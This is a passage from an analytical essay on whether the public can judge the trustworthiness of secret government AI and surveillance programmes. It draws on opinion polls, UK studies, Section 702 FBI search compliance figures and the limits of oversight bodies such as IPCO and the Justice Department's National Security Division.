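When a survey asks about a shallow secret, people know only the outline of what they are judging. If a pollster asks whether they trust the Pentagon to use AI properly in intelligence work, one person might imagine software that translates intercepted radio messages, and another might imagine software that picks targets for drones. Both might answer seven out of ten while rating different things. A newspaper story that reveals more details could change their answers even if the programme stayed the same.

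A pollster can't ask about a programme whose existence is secret without revealing it. A survey could instead describe ten programmes, nine invented and one real, and ask which of them people would accept. The answers would show whether people approve of such a programme, but not whether they trust the officials who run it. A description detailed enough to be useful might also give the secret away.

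General survey questions about an agency cover its deep secrets in a sense, because someone who trusts the agency relies on it even in matters she knows nothing about. But her trust can't change with what the agency does there. If misuse of an unsuspected programme doubled, survey results wouldn't change, at least until someone leaked it.

### Difficulties for an evaluator

Even for a shallow secret, outsiders rarely know how much officials use the system. The federal AI inventory leaves out almost all national security uses, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency runs an AI search ten times a day or ten million times. Use can also grow unnoticed, without a new law or programme. Sir Brian Leveson, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, warned that AI could let investigations cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible", according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national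 security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. If trust stayed level during such an expansion, people would be trusting the agency with much more than before without knowing it.

A secret reform may have no visible start date. If a classified directive gives an inspector general access to an agency's AI logs, a pollster doesn't know which surveys came before the reform and which came after. Asking the same questions every year partly solves this, because analysts can go back to the answers if the government later declassifies the date. But a reform the public hasn't heard of can hardly affect its trust, so analysts would probably find only the effect of the announcement.

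The public learns about secret programmes mainly through leaks, and people rarely leak proof that officials followed the rules. As in the earlier worked example, people who hear only bad news may trust the agencies less than their conduct deserves. Leaks also come out long after the conduct they describe. Snowden's documents covered programmes that had already run for years, so a fall in trust in 2013 would not have meant that the agencies behaved worse that year.

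People who know little about a programme are likely to judge the agency's reputation instead of the programme itself. Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas (2025) studied this in Britain using a June 2023 YouGov survey of 2,068 adults. Just under 60% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the intelligence agencies, compared with the 27% who trusted the government, according to official statistics. Yet more than a quarter had never heard of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, and nearly half answered "don't know" to some questions about its powers. About 29% thought MI6, which spies abroad, could legally break into private property in Britain, and only 23% thought it could not.

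About a fifth of respondents said films and television drama informed their view of the agencies, while 8% named official sources. A spy film may improve an agency's reputation, but it provides no evidence about whether officials keep an AI system within its limits.

People who knew more about the agencies' powers also trusted them more. This doesn't show that information creates trust, because educated people and those interested in the subject may be both better informed and more trusting. Hiscoke and colleagues also cite focus groups in which people seemed more resigned to surveillance than trusting of those who conduct it. A survey may count both attitudes as moderate trust, even though people can be resigned because they think objecting is pointless, without having decided to rely on anyone.

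Intelligence agencies also have difficulty commissioning surveys of their own citizens. Busby and Slick (2018), in *Glasnost for US Intelligence*, argue that regular polling would probably be the most reliable way for American agencies to test their efforts at openness, but that it "would stir uncomfortable memories of Cold War-era projects". Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, does commission such polls. EKOS Research Associates (2025) measured trust in the service and compared the results with surveys from 2018 and 2021. The survey's stated purpose was to shape the service's communications and help measure their success, which gives CSIS a reason to care more about whether trust rises than about whether it is justified.

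An overseer would be a better sponsor, because its job is to check the agency rather than promote it. Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman already commissions surveys about police complaints. But even an overseer has an interest in looking effective, so it too should commit in advance to publishing the results.

### The University of Texas polls

A series of polls by the University of Texas comes closest to directly testing whether openness raises trust in secret agencies. The polls cover American intelligence agencies in general, not their use of AI.

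After Snowden's leaks, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, launched a Transparency Initiative to help the public understand what the intelligence agencies do, which laws limit them and who oversees them. Busby and Slick identify two assumptions behind it: that people who understood the agencies better would be more inclined to think them legitimate and their work necessary, and that the gain in trust would outweigh the drawbacks of working more openly. Both assumptions could hold without the agencies behaving any better, so even a clear rise in trust would not have shown that the agencies had become more trustworthy.

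The university hired the polling company YouGov to run the first survey in 2017. The table compares its results with those of the 2020 survey, published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021), and with the 2024 results in Slick, Nguyen and Busby's *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*. Where the 2020 report gives two slightly different figures for the same question, the table shows both.

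| Share of Americans who thought the agencies | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| were effective on Americans' privacy and civil liberties | 43% | 51–52% | 48% |
| were effective at preventing terrorist attacks | 75% | 85–86% | 83% |
| played a vital role in national security | 56% | 64% | 62% |

Busby and Slick were probably paraphrasing loosely when they described the privacy question in the first poll as asking how well the agencies were "protecting" privacy and civil liberties. The later reports have "respecting", and Slick and colleagues write that they have used that word in the question since the study began. They use both words when they discuss the answers. The difference could matter, because an agency might respect people's privacy without protecting it from foreign hackers.

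Each poll had a final sample of 1,000. YouGov interviewed somewhat more people, 1,251 in 2017 and 1,121 in 2024, and then selected 1,000 who matched the population on gender, age, race and education. The margin of error was about 3.5 points in both 2020 and 2024. If the 2017 poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between two polls is

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points.

The rise from 43% to 48% is therefore at the edge of what these polls can distinguish from chance. The true change could be anything from almost nothing to about ten points. Rounding alone could determine whether the rise passes that threshold, because a reported difference of five points could really be four or six. If opinion truly rose by five points, a pair of polls like these would detect the change only about half the time.

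The 2020 figure is more informative than a comparison of the first and last polls. The privacy rating rose by eight or nine points between 2017 and 2020, which is too much to be explained by chance, then fell by three or four, which may be chance. The whole rise took place during Donald Trump's first term, when intelligence officials "deliberately lowered their public profiles", according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and avoided testifying openly at the yearly hearings on threats to the country. In 2021 the incoming director, Avril Haines, promised to make transparency a priority, but the rating was no higher three years later. If openness were the main influence on trust, one would expect the opposite pattern. The initiative's defenders could reply that openness takes years to have an effect.

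The other two ratings also weaken the case for crediting the initiative. The Chicago Council describes doubts about privacy and civil liberties as the initiative's main concern, so if the initiative were responsible, the privacy rating should have improved the most. From 2017 to 2024 it rose by five points, while the rating for preventing terrorism rose by eight and the share who thought the agencies vital rose by six. A general improvement in the agencies' reputation would explain all three increases. Either the initiative or several years without a terrorist attack on the scale of September 2001 might have caused that improvement.

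Even a large, well-timed rise would have been hard to interpret. The initiative published its principles in 2015 and the first poll was in 2017, so there is no comparable figure from before it began. The initiative was also aimed at all Americans, which left no group to compare against. Its direct audience was small. In 2024 only 18% of people named official websites, testimony and public statements as their main source of news about intelligence. If the initiative had raised the privacy rating by ten points among those people and nobody else, the national figure would have risen by less than two.

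Views also varied by party. In 2024, 65% of Democrats thought the agencies were effective at protecting privacy, compared with 41% of Republicans. In 2020, when Trump was president, Democrats were slightly more sceptical than others.

Opinion changed much more on whether the agencies help the president develop sound foreign policies. In 2020, 79% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought they did. In 2024, under Joe Biden, the figures were 54% and 85%. Slick and colleagues point out that the public can see almost nothing of this work, so people were probably judging the president. People may also be judging the president when they answer questions about classified AI, which is at least as hard to see.

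Throughout the series, between 20% and 24% of people said they had no opinion of the agencies or lacked the information to form one. In 2024, 28% of women and 15% of men gave this answer. The overall share was about the same at the end of the series as at the beginning, even after Trump's attacks on the agencies and years of official efforts at openness.

The researchers also found little agreement about who oversees the agencies. In 2024, 28% of people chose the National Security Council, which advises the president, 22% Congress, 21% the heads of the agencies themselves, 13% the courts, 11% the president and 6% the media. The researchers read this as uncertainty about the system, and it probably is. But the question, as printed in the 2020 report, asks who "should be" principally responsible, so someone who knows that Congress has the job could still choose the courts. The choices also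 left out inspectors general and the privacy board, so the poll could not show whether people had heard of them.

*Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) concludes that transparency efforts have not overcome public concern about privacy. That fairly describes the 48%, but it doesn't show that the initiative failed, since the figure might have been lower without it. The researchers ran another poll in summer 2025, after Trump returned to office. Anyone who uses that poll to judge the initiative will have to allow for the change of president and for a wider decline in trust. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) reports that trust in government information has fallen since 2024 on subjects from the economy to elections.

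### What people learn about oversight

The Texas polls measured people's opinions but gave them no information about the agencies. A British study, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), measured opinions and also gave participants this information. It combined a survey with a citizens' panel of 33 people, who discussed the subject in more depth. The researchers worked for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body for AI. Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults online for the survey in October and November 2024, plus an extra 519 people aged 18 to 24 (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025).

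Support for security agencies' use of personal data depended heavily on the purpose, which a single question about trusting the agencies with data would not have shown. According to Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security* (2025), almost 80% of respondents supported it for investigating terrorism and serious crime, and 75% for detecting foreign spies. About half supported it for shaping the agencies' long-term strategies, and less than a third approved of sharing data with companies.

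Accounts of the study conflict on how many people support creating automated tools to predict people's behaviour, a purpose that matters particularly for AI. Computer Weekly wrote that only one person in ten supported such tools. Northumbria University, where study co-author Marion Oswald is a professor, reports 42% in favour and 28% against. The university's figures are more likely to be right, because the university is closer to the research and Tech Monitor also reports 28% opposition.

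Powell and colleagues found that people did not consider automated processing inherently more intrusive than human processing, and that they cared about accuracy and fairness as much as privacy. This suggests that adding AI to a surveillance programme may not change trust much by itself, and that people will judge the programme by what the agency does with the results.

In the survey, 61% of people said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7% said they understood it a lot. Tech Monitor reported that only 15% were fully aware that agencies can gather data on British residents without their knowledge. People wanted strong oversight for every use of data but knew very little about the oversight that already exists.

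Oswald said that many people had assumed oversight was minimal and were "surprised and reassured" to learn what agencies must do before they collect data. Powell and colleagues conclude that making people more aware of the oversight system would probably raise trust significantly.

The evidence for that prediction is weak. The system could reassure people in this way only if somebody explained it to them, as presumably happened in the panel of 33. Panel members have time to ask questions, they hear one another's reactions, and they may want to be polite to the organisers. In the Belgian experiments described earlier, people who read about safeguards on government AI trusted it little more than people who didn't. The panel members may have reacted more strongly because they started with a very low opinion of British oversight, or because discussion persuades people more than reading a paragraph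 does.

Learning more can also worry people. Computer Weekly reports that people became more concerned when they learned about some of the agencies' activities, such as collecting facial recognition data. A campaign that explained the safeguards but not the powers would probably raise trust more than one that explained both, but it would give people a less accurate picture.

A larger experiment could test the prediction cheaply. Researchers could give a random half of 3,000 people a short, accurate account of how commissioners approve warrants and inspect agencies, then ask all 3,000 whether they support predictive tools. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 42% to 47%. A third group could read about the agencies' powers as well as the safeguards.

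The panel members learned that the overseers were stronger than they had thought, which is a good reason for more confidence if strong overseers deter misuse. This discovery also makes any clean reports that those overseers have published more convincing. But a description of the approval process doesn't show what share of misuse an overseer finds, so the panel members would also have needed evidence of the overseers' results.

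### Whose interests the agency serves

People may also distrust a security agency because they doubt its motives, whatever they think of its overseers. In *What's in it for us?*, Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb (2021) studied three beliefs about security agencies: that they act in the community's interests (benevolence), that they do their job well (competence), and that they keep to acceptable moral values and don't abuse their power (integrity).

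The researchers held 12 day-long meetings in nine European countries in spring 2014, each with about 25 tables of around eight people. Each meeting covered two of three technologies: cameras that automatically spot suspicious behaviour, tracking of people's smartphones, and deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic. Participants read a magazine about the technologies beforehand, then watched short films, discussed them and voted on questions with keypads. They found the cameras the least intrusive and deep packet inspection the most.

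Degli Esposti and colleagues then estimated how each belief was related to support, separately for the people most critical of a technology and those most favourable to it. Belief in the agencies' benevolence was associated with greater support for all three technologies in both groups. Belief in their competence was related to support for phone tracking and deep packet inspection in both groups, but to support for the cameras only among supporters. Belief in their integrity was related to support only among critics, and only for the two more intrusive technologies.

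The participants had learned something about each technology before they voted, unlike most people who answer a poll. But the researchers measured beliefs and support on the same day, so the results don't show which came first. Someone who dislikes phone tracking for other reasons may conclude that an agency that uses it can't have good intentions. The meetings also took place less than a year after Snowden's first leaks, when abuse of power by security agencies was in the news.

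If the pattern holds for AI, inspection reports may do most to persuade critics of intrusive systems, because integrity mattered to these people. The reports would do less for someone who doubts that the agency cares about her community. For example, a member of a minority that the police often stop might believe a report that officers followed the rules in 99% of searches, and still think the rules allow them to search too many people like her. She and a neighbour who thinks the report is a cover-up might both rate their trust in the police at three out of ten. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking separately whether the police follow their rules and whether those rules serve people like the respondent.

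## A secret programme with published compliance figures: Section 702

Reviewers who can see a secret programme's records can count misuse directly, which no opinion poll can do. The US government publishes such counts for its searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 governs surveillance, not AI, so its record can't show how officials would use AI. But it is a useful test of oversight because the searches are secret, the government tightened the rules several times between 2019 and 2024, and reviewers measured breaches before and after.

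### What the law allows

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad. Usually once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the categories of intelligence the government wants and its procedures for choosing targets and searching the data, but no judge approves individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024.

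The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages when they communicate with a target. FBI agents can search the stored data for an American's name, phone number or email address, a search officials call a "U.S. person query". The search collects no new data and covers only the FBI's share, which came from about 3% of targets in 2025. It can still let an agent read an American's private messages without a warrant.

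An agent may search only for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search to bring up little else. An agent who searched for a neighbour's name out of curiosity would break this rule even if the search found nothing.

### Who reviews the searches

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) do most of the checking. They are in the same department as the FBI but don't work for it, and they must report every breach they find to the surveillance court. The FBI also has its own auditors. ODNI, the congressional committees, the department's inspector general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board oversee the programme too.

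NSD's lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's search systems. They work from logs the FBI sends them each week and ask agents about searches that need explaining, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

### The reforms and the number of searches

From about 2016 NSD found a growing number of improper searches, many by agents who misunderstood the rule. In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's search procedures, as agents were applying them, violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The FBI responded in 2019 by making agents label any search for information about an American and give a reason before they could see the results. But agents could pick the reason from a menu, and serious breaches continued. One agent ran a batch search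 on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Others searched for members of Congress and for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests.

Many agents also searched Section 702 data without meaning to, because the FBI's systems included it unless they opted out. The FBI reversed that default in June and August 2021. The table shows the main reforms alongside the number of searches for Americans in each 12-month period from December to November. The count leaves out repeated searches for the same term.

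| Period | Main reforms during the period | Searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | The FBI creates an internal audit office | 852,894 |
| 2020–21 | Systems leave out Section 702 data by default; lawyers must approve large batches of searches; agents must write out their reasons | 2,964,643 |
| 2021–22 | Senior officials must approve searches for politicians and journalists | 119,383 |
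| 2022–23 | Agents face escalating penalties for repeated careless searches | 57,094 |
| 2023–24 | A new law requires prior approval by a lawyer or supervisor, and a Justice Department audit, for every search for an American | 5,518 |
| 2024–25 | The 2024 rules remain in force | 7,413 |

News reports often start from a higher figure. UPI (2022) reported 3,394,053 searches for 2020–21, a count that included repeated searches. About 1.9 million of them were connected with a single investigation into foreign hackers. ODNI (2023) then introduced the present method and published the old and new figures side by side. Fox News (2023) reported that the FBI made about 204,000 searches in 2021–22, counted by the old method.

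Comparing 3.4 million searches with 5,518 therefore mixes two counting methods, but the fall is about as large under a single method. Unique searches fell by 99.8% between 2020–21 and 2023–24, and by 99.4% between 2019–20, before the surge in searches about hackers, and 2023–24.

The new figure counts distinct search terms, not searches or people. If ten agents search for the same email address, it counts once, a limitation that EPIC has criticised. If an agent searches for one person by name, phone number and passport number, that counts as three. If a batch of 50 searches includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

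The latest figure is 34% higher than the one before, although ODNI says it "slightly increased". The Record (2026) reported that the FBI's letter to Congress gave no reason for the rise. One possible cause is an increase in searches for material that prosecutors must disclose in court cases. The 2024 law allows these searches, although it bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. They rose from 113 to 1,081, which could account for about half of the increase if the FBI includes them in the total and counts them the same way.

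### How many searches followed the rules

Three official documents give almost the same compliance rate for searches since the 2024 law. They are the inspector general's review, the privacy board's 2026 staff report (as summarised by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and a government leaflet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Document | Searches covered | Period | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
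| Inspector general | 9,089 searches that agents labelled as being for Americans, including repeats | 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025 | 98.6% |
| Inspector general | 10,667 searches that agents labelled as being for foreigners, at 19 FBI offices | 60 to 90 days at each office, up to January 2025 | 98.6% |
| Privacy board staff | FBI searches for Americans | Not stated in the blog's summary | 98.5% |
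| Government leaflet | Searches for Americans that the FBI identified and NSD reviewed | Not stated; published 25 March 2026 | 98.9% |

These rates are not independent measurements, because the inspector general's and the leaflet's are both based on NSD's reviews, and the privacy board staff's may be too. The small differences between them don't show a trend, because two of the rates have no stated period.

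The inspector general's report gives the most detail. Of the 9,089 searches for Americans, 127 broke a rule, and 68 of those failed the legal test for a proper search. In 37 of the 68, the agent had mistyped a search term. In another 13, the search was too broad, usually because the agent had left out a limit that a lawyer had approved. The other 18, about one in 500 of all the searches, lacked enough facts to justify them. Most of the remaining 59 breaches were searches that met the legal test but lacked a lawyer's approval.

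NSD found that 9.4% of the searches it reviewed in 2021 failed the legal test, and 3.1% of those in 2022. The equivalent figure for the year after the 2024 law is 0.7%. The starting point is uncertain, but every estimate here is far above 0.7%. FBI auditors found a failure rate of 18% in a sample from April 2020 to March 2021, which also included data from other surveillance powers. Fox News reported that officials told Congress that up to 30% of the searches in 2020–21 were errors.

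The improvement is more convincing because NSD's checks became more thorough over the same period. In 2023 the surveillance court warned that NSD could examine only a fraction of searches and might have missed serious violations. Since the 2024 law, NSD has reviewed every search that agents label as being for an American, and it has found a much lower rate of breaches.

### What the reforms achieved

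The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed engaged in the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. The inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because the FBI had made so many within a few years.

The timing suggests that the change of default did the most to reduce the count, which fell by 96% in the following year, before the new penalties or the 2024 law. In April 2022 the surveillance court called the new default the only apparent explanation for a steep fall in searches over three months. If that is right, more of the improvement came from correcting the software than from making agents afraid of being caught. Oversight still deserves credit, because NSD had found the accidental searches and the department's leaders ordered the change.

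The later fall probably had more to do with the new rules. Between 2023 and 2024 the FBI's count fell by 90%. Over the same period, three other intelligence agencies together roughly doubled the number of terms for Americans that they used or approved for searching the contents of messages, from 3,755 to 7,845. The agencies have different jobs and count slightly differently, but a general drop in demand for such searches would not explain this pattern.

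Penalties were rare. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI examined more than 800 cases under its accountability procedures and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Even so, several witnesses told the inspector general that agents feared "FISA jail", their name for losing access after a mistake.

Fewer searches are not always better. Several FBI and NSD officials worried that agents were failing to run searches that could reveal a threat, and the privacy board's staff raised a similar concern. None of the agents the inspector general interviewed admitted to being reluctant to search, though some had heard of colleagues who were. A compliance rate can't show whether agents skipped useful searches, because it covers only the searches they made.

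The FBI's auditors also developed software that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and lists the reasons. It resembles the tools in OpenAI's pledge, but it is simpler and is meant for training FBI agents. It was not yet in use when the inspector general reviewed it, and some witnesses feared that agents would abandon a proper search because the software had rated it risky.

### Searches that nobody counted

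In August 2024 NSD learned of a feature in the FBI's main search system that let agents looking at a foreign target's communications open a list of the people in contact with that target, pick one and read that person's messages. NSD concluded that this was a search for an American if the person was an American. But the system didn't require a reason or a lawyer's approval, and it kept no record of the search.

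NSD told the surveillance court and had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025. The FBI later changed the system to record these searches and prompt for the usual approvals, then switched the filter back on. Some of the increase in the 2025 count could therefore come from including a kind of search that had previously gone unrecorded.

NSD thought most of the unrecorded searches would have passed the legal test, because they only narrowed a search the agent had already made. But they probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and records, so counting even a modest number of them would lower the compliance rate. If agents had used the filter to search for Americans 1,000 times without approval during the inspector general's review year, overall compliance would have been about 89% rather than 98.6%.

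The filter is less likely to explain the whole fall in searches. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year after the 2024 law. To bring the 2023–24 total back to the level of two years earlier, each would have had to make roughly 45 to 75 uncounted searches for Americans, or about one a week, which is possible. To return to the 2020–21 level, each would have had to make more than 1,000. The evidence for the early fall is therefore much stronger than for the later one. During the later fall, stricter rules also gave agents a reason to prefer a tool that didn't require approval.

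The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, goes further in *FISA Section 702* (2026), arguing that the true number of searches in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable" and that the 2025 figures are also incomplete. It bases the second claim on New York Times and Washington Post reports about a March 2026 court opinion that was still classified when the Brennan Center wrote in April. According to those reports, the FBI had been using another, similar filter without following the 2024 rules, and the National Security Agency and the CIA had similar tools.

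The inspector general's report supports the claim about 2024, but the claim about 2025 depends on press accounts of a document that the public couldn't read. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a search. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that the filters select from information that "had already been pulled from the bigger pile" of data. A defender of the filters could argue that sorting the results of a proper search is not a new search. But an agent could then search for a foreigner, which requires no lawyer's approval, and use the filters to pick out and read messages because they involved an American.

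Mislabelling is a simpler gap. In the samples of searches that agents had labelled as being for foreigners, NSD found that 66, or 0.6%, were really for Americans. One agent who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of them. If agents made a million searches with that label in a year, the same rate would mean 6,000 mislabelled searches, about as many as the official count of searches for Americans.

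### How independent the figures are

The critics are right that the data come from the agencies. The FBI produces the logs, and NSD, which judges the searches, also represents the government before the surveillance court. The inspector general relied on NSD's legal judgments and did not review individual searches, so its report can show only how many breaches NSD found.

NSD's record suggests that it does more than approve what the FBI does. It reported tens of thousands of improper searches to the court, as well as the filter that undermined the government's statistics. An overseer that wanted to protect the FBI would have had good reason to keep quiet about both. The surveillance court has also been sceptical. When the government reported that the FBI had not searched for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime during a three-month period, the court wrote that this "strains credulity".

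The staff report from the privacy board (PCLOB) provides weaker support. The board announced that the reforms since 2023 were having "positive privacy and civil liberties effects". Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) explains that the staff issued the report while the board lacked a quorum. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Senator Ron Wyden objected that the report omitted a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, which the board had covered in a classified annex in 2023. If he is right, some searches may comply with rules whose meaning the public doesn't know.

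Some of the checks are also fragile. The FBI's national security audit unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. The legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026, although the FBI told the inspector general that it would keep reviewing them all with NSD. The FBI declined a recommendation to record every request to search for politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects, including those its deputy director doesn't approve. Without those records, an overseer can't tell how often the deputy director turns a request down.

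### How Congress and the public responded

Improper searches united Trump supporters on the right of the Republican Party and Democrats concerned with civil liberties in an unusual alliance, according to the Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). The law nearly lapsed in 2024 before Congress renewed it for two years. It was next due to expire on 20 April 2026, but stayed in force until 12 June, when it lapsed for the first time. Opposition in both parties had blocked attempts at a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

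Surveillance continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until that expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore and extend the law. Supporters want to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, while opponents want a separate debate and a warrant requirement for searches for Americans. Whether the defence bill would include the renewal was still undecided on 18 November. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took its seats, over the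 objections of privacy advocates.

The lapse is poor evidence that legislators disbelieved the compliance figures. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the failed House vote came during a separate fight over who should lead the intelligence agencies. Compliance figures also can't resolve the dispute about warrants, because a legislator could accept that 98.6% of searches followed the rules and still think the rules should require a judge's approval.

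The improvement seems to have had little effect on public opinion. In the University of Texas polls described earlier, the intelligence agencies' privacy rating did not rise between 2020 and 2024, although the FBI's recorded searches had fallen by more than 99%. Few respondents are likely to have seen the figures, so this doesn't show that people considered the evidence and rejected it.

### Did the figures give the public a reason to trust?

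For recorded searches, the published figures give a citizen good reason to believe that agents using the normal search function mostly followed the rules after the 2024 law. If agents had still been failing the legal test at the 2021 rate, NSD would have found about 850 failures among the 9,089 searches it reviewed, but it found 68. Unless NSD had become much more lenient, that result would have been very unlikely without a real improvement, so its likelihood ratio is high.

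The compliance figures gave the public almost no reason to trust the government on unrecorded searches. The rate would have been 98.6% whether agents had used the filter to search for Americans ten times or 10,000 times, so its likelihood ratio for those two cases is 1.

The public also lacked a clear warning about this gap. ODNI's April 2026 table of FBI searches and the government leaflet both give the figure of 5,518 without mentioning the filter. Readers could learn of the problem from the inspector general's report, but only if they knew to look there. A warning beside the number would have made the official figures more credible, though less impressive.

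The bad news also took a long time to reach the public. NSD learned of the filter in August 2024. The surveillance court discussed it in an opinion of 18 March 2025, which the government published on 12 September, almost 13 months after NSD found out. The 2024 law allows 180 days for the declassification review of important opinions, and the government took 178. On the same timetable, the March 2026 opinion would have become public around September, after the congressional vote due in April and the law's lapse in June. The favourable statistics were available before both dates.

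## Giving the public evidence without revealing secrets

The Section 702 figures come from lawyers who can read the FBI's search logs. A citizen who doubts their count can't check it, because the searches are secret. She would have better evidence if reviewers with different interests had agreed on the count, if the lawyers published how much misuse they miss, or if the FBI used cryptography to prove facts about its logs without revealing the logs themselves. All three methods still require her to trust somebody and leave some misuse hidden.

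### Reviewers with security clearances

Governments usually let a few people with security clearances read the records and publish a judgment. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) does this. Its judicial commissioners, all serving or former senior judges, approve the most intrusive warrants.

The public sees a yearly report with statistics, breaches and some criticism. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* describes "robust compliance standards" but also continued concerns about outdated computer systems for handling intercepted material. Such published criticism is evidence that IPCO does not automatically approve what it oversees. The report also covers the use of AI in surveillance.

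Some of the reassurance is weaker than it sounds. According to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, there were just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023, and commissioners refused few applications for the more intrusive powers. IPCO attributes the low number of refusals to careful applicants and rigorous commissioners. But lenient commissioners would also refuse few applications, so the public can't tell from the number alone whether commissioners are rigorous or lenient. In an early foreword, the IPCO commissioner cited "the low proportion of errors that are reported" as evidence of high compliance, but the proportion would also be low if agencies failed to notice or report their errors.

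The public has to trust that the reviewers are independent, and that independence depends partly on who appoints them. The prime minister appoints judicial commissioners, and IPCO's *Update Spring 2025* (2025) announced new three-year terms for three of them. A commissioner who wants another term has a reason not to embarrass the government that grants it, although senior judges also have reputations to protect. Appointing commissioners for a single longer term, with the opposition's consent, would weaken that incentive.

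The prime minister can remove passages from the yearly report and may also take months to release it. The commissioner sent the 2024 report to the prime minister on 24 July 2025 (IPCO, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025), and Parliament received it on 16 December, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). By then, some of the conduct it covers was almost two years old.

Reviewers can also come to share the agency's outlook. They hear about threats from officials every week and rarely meet the people under surveillance. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also points to a cruder cause, which is that regulators may hope for a well-paid job with an organisation they regulate. Nguyen concludes that expert regulators only move the choice between trust and transparency from the agency to the people who check it. A ban on later jobs with the agency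 would help, and so would a security-cleared advocate who argues the other side.

Published dissent lets outsiders see whether reviewers think for themselves. When the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, the public could see that one judge disagreed. A body that publishes only agreed conclusions hides such disagreements, and its unanimous reports are less informative because outsiders cannot tell whether members were free to object.

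Agreement between overseers is stronger evidence if they have rival interests, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. For example, if an overseer finds serious misuse in 60% of misused programmes and wrongly reports it in 2% of proper ones, one clean report raises a citizen's confidence that a programme is run properly from 70% to 85%. A second clean report from an equally good overseer raises it to 93% if the two make their mistakes independently, but leaves it at 85% if the second overseer misses exactly what the first one misses.

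An opposition legislator gains from exposing misuse and a governing-party legislator gains from hiding it, so they are less likely than two colleagues to make the same mistakes. A report that finds no misuse is therefore good evidence if both sign it, while an accusation from the opposition member alone is weaker evidence. This check fails if both parties approved the programme and would share the blame, or if both legislators depend on the same agency briefings. Neither legislator can report misuse in a programme they haven't been told about.

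### Published methods and statistics

An overseer can make its judgment easier to assess by publishing how it reached it. An article in Just Security, written while the Biden administration was preparing its memorandum on AI in national security, called for each agency to publish a yearly report on its national security AI. The report would give error rates, list who may use each system, and count the effects on people in the United States. It would be modeled on the yearly surveillance statistics that include Section 702 searches. The article also warned that existing disclosures can omit essential facts. For example, the FBI uses AI to process and score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment of that system did not mention AI.

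To estimate misuse, the public needs to know how many times officials used a system, how many uses the overseer reviewed, how it chose them and how many breaches it found. Without these details, the public can't calculate a misuse rate from IPCO's 386 inspections in 2023, because an inspection might cover ten files or ten thousand. A count of breaches also needs this context. Police Professional's *Report published on use of covert powers* records a fall in British errors over internet addresses from 506 in 2019 to 109 in 2020. That is encouraging, but a reader would also want to know how many requests there were and how thoroughly anyone checked for errors.

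A more useful statement would be: "Officials used the system 2 million times. We drew 3,000 uses at random and found 12 breaches." That suggests a breach rate of 0.4%, or about 8,000 breaches in all, and reveals no targets or techniques. But if reviewers recognise only 20% of the breaches they see, the true number is about 40,000, so the overseer has to publish its detection rate too.

Even statistics can reveal secrets. If a monthly count jumps from zero to three, a criminal gang might realize that an investigation has started. Yearly figures and ranges reduce this risk but make the evidence less precise.

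### Planted test cases

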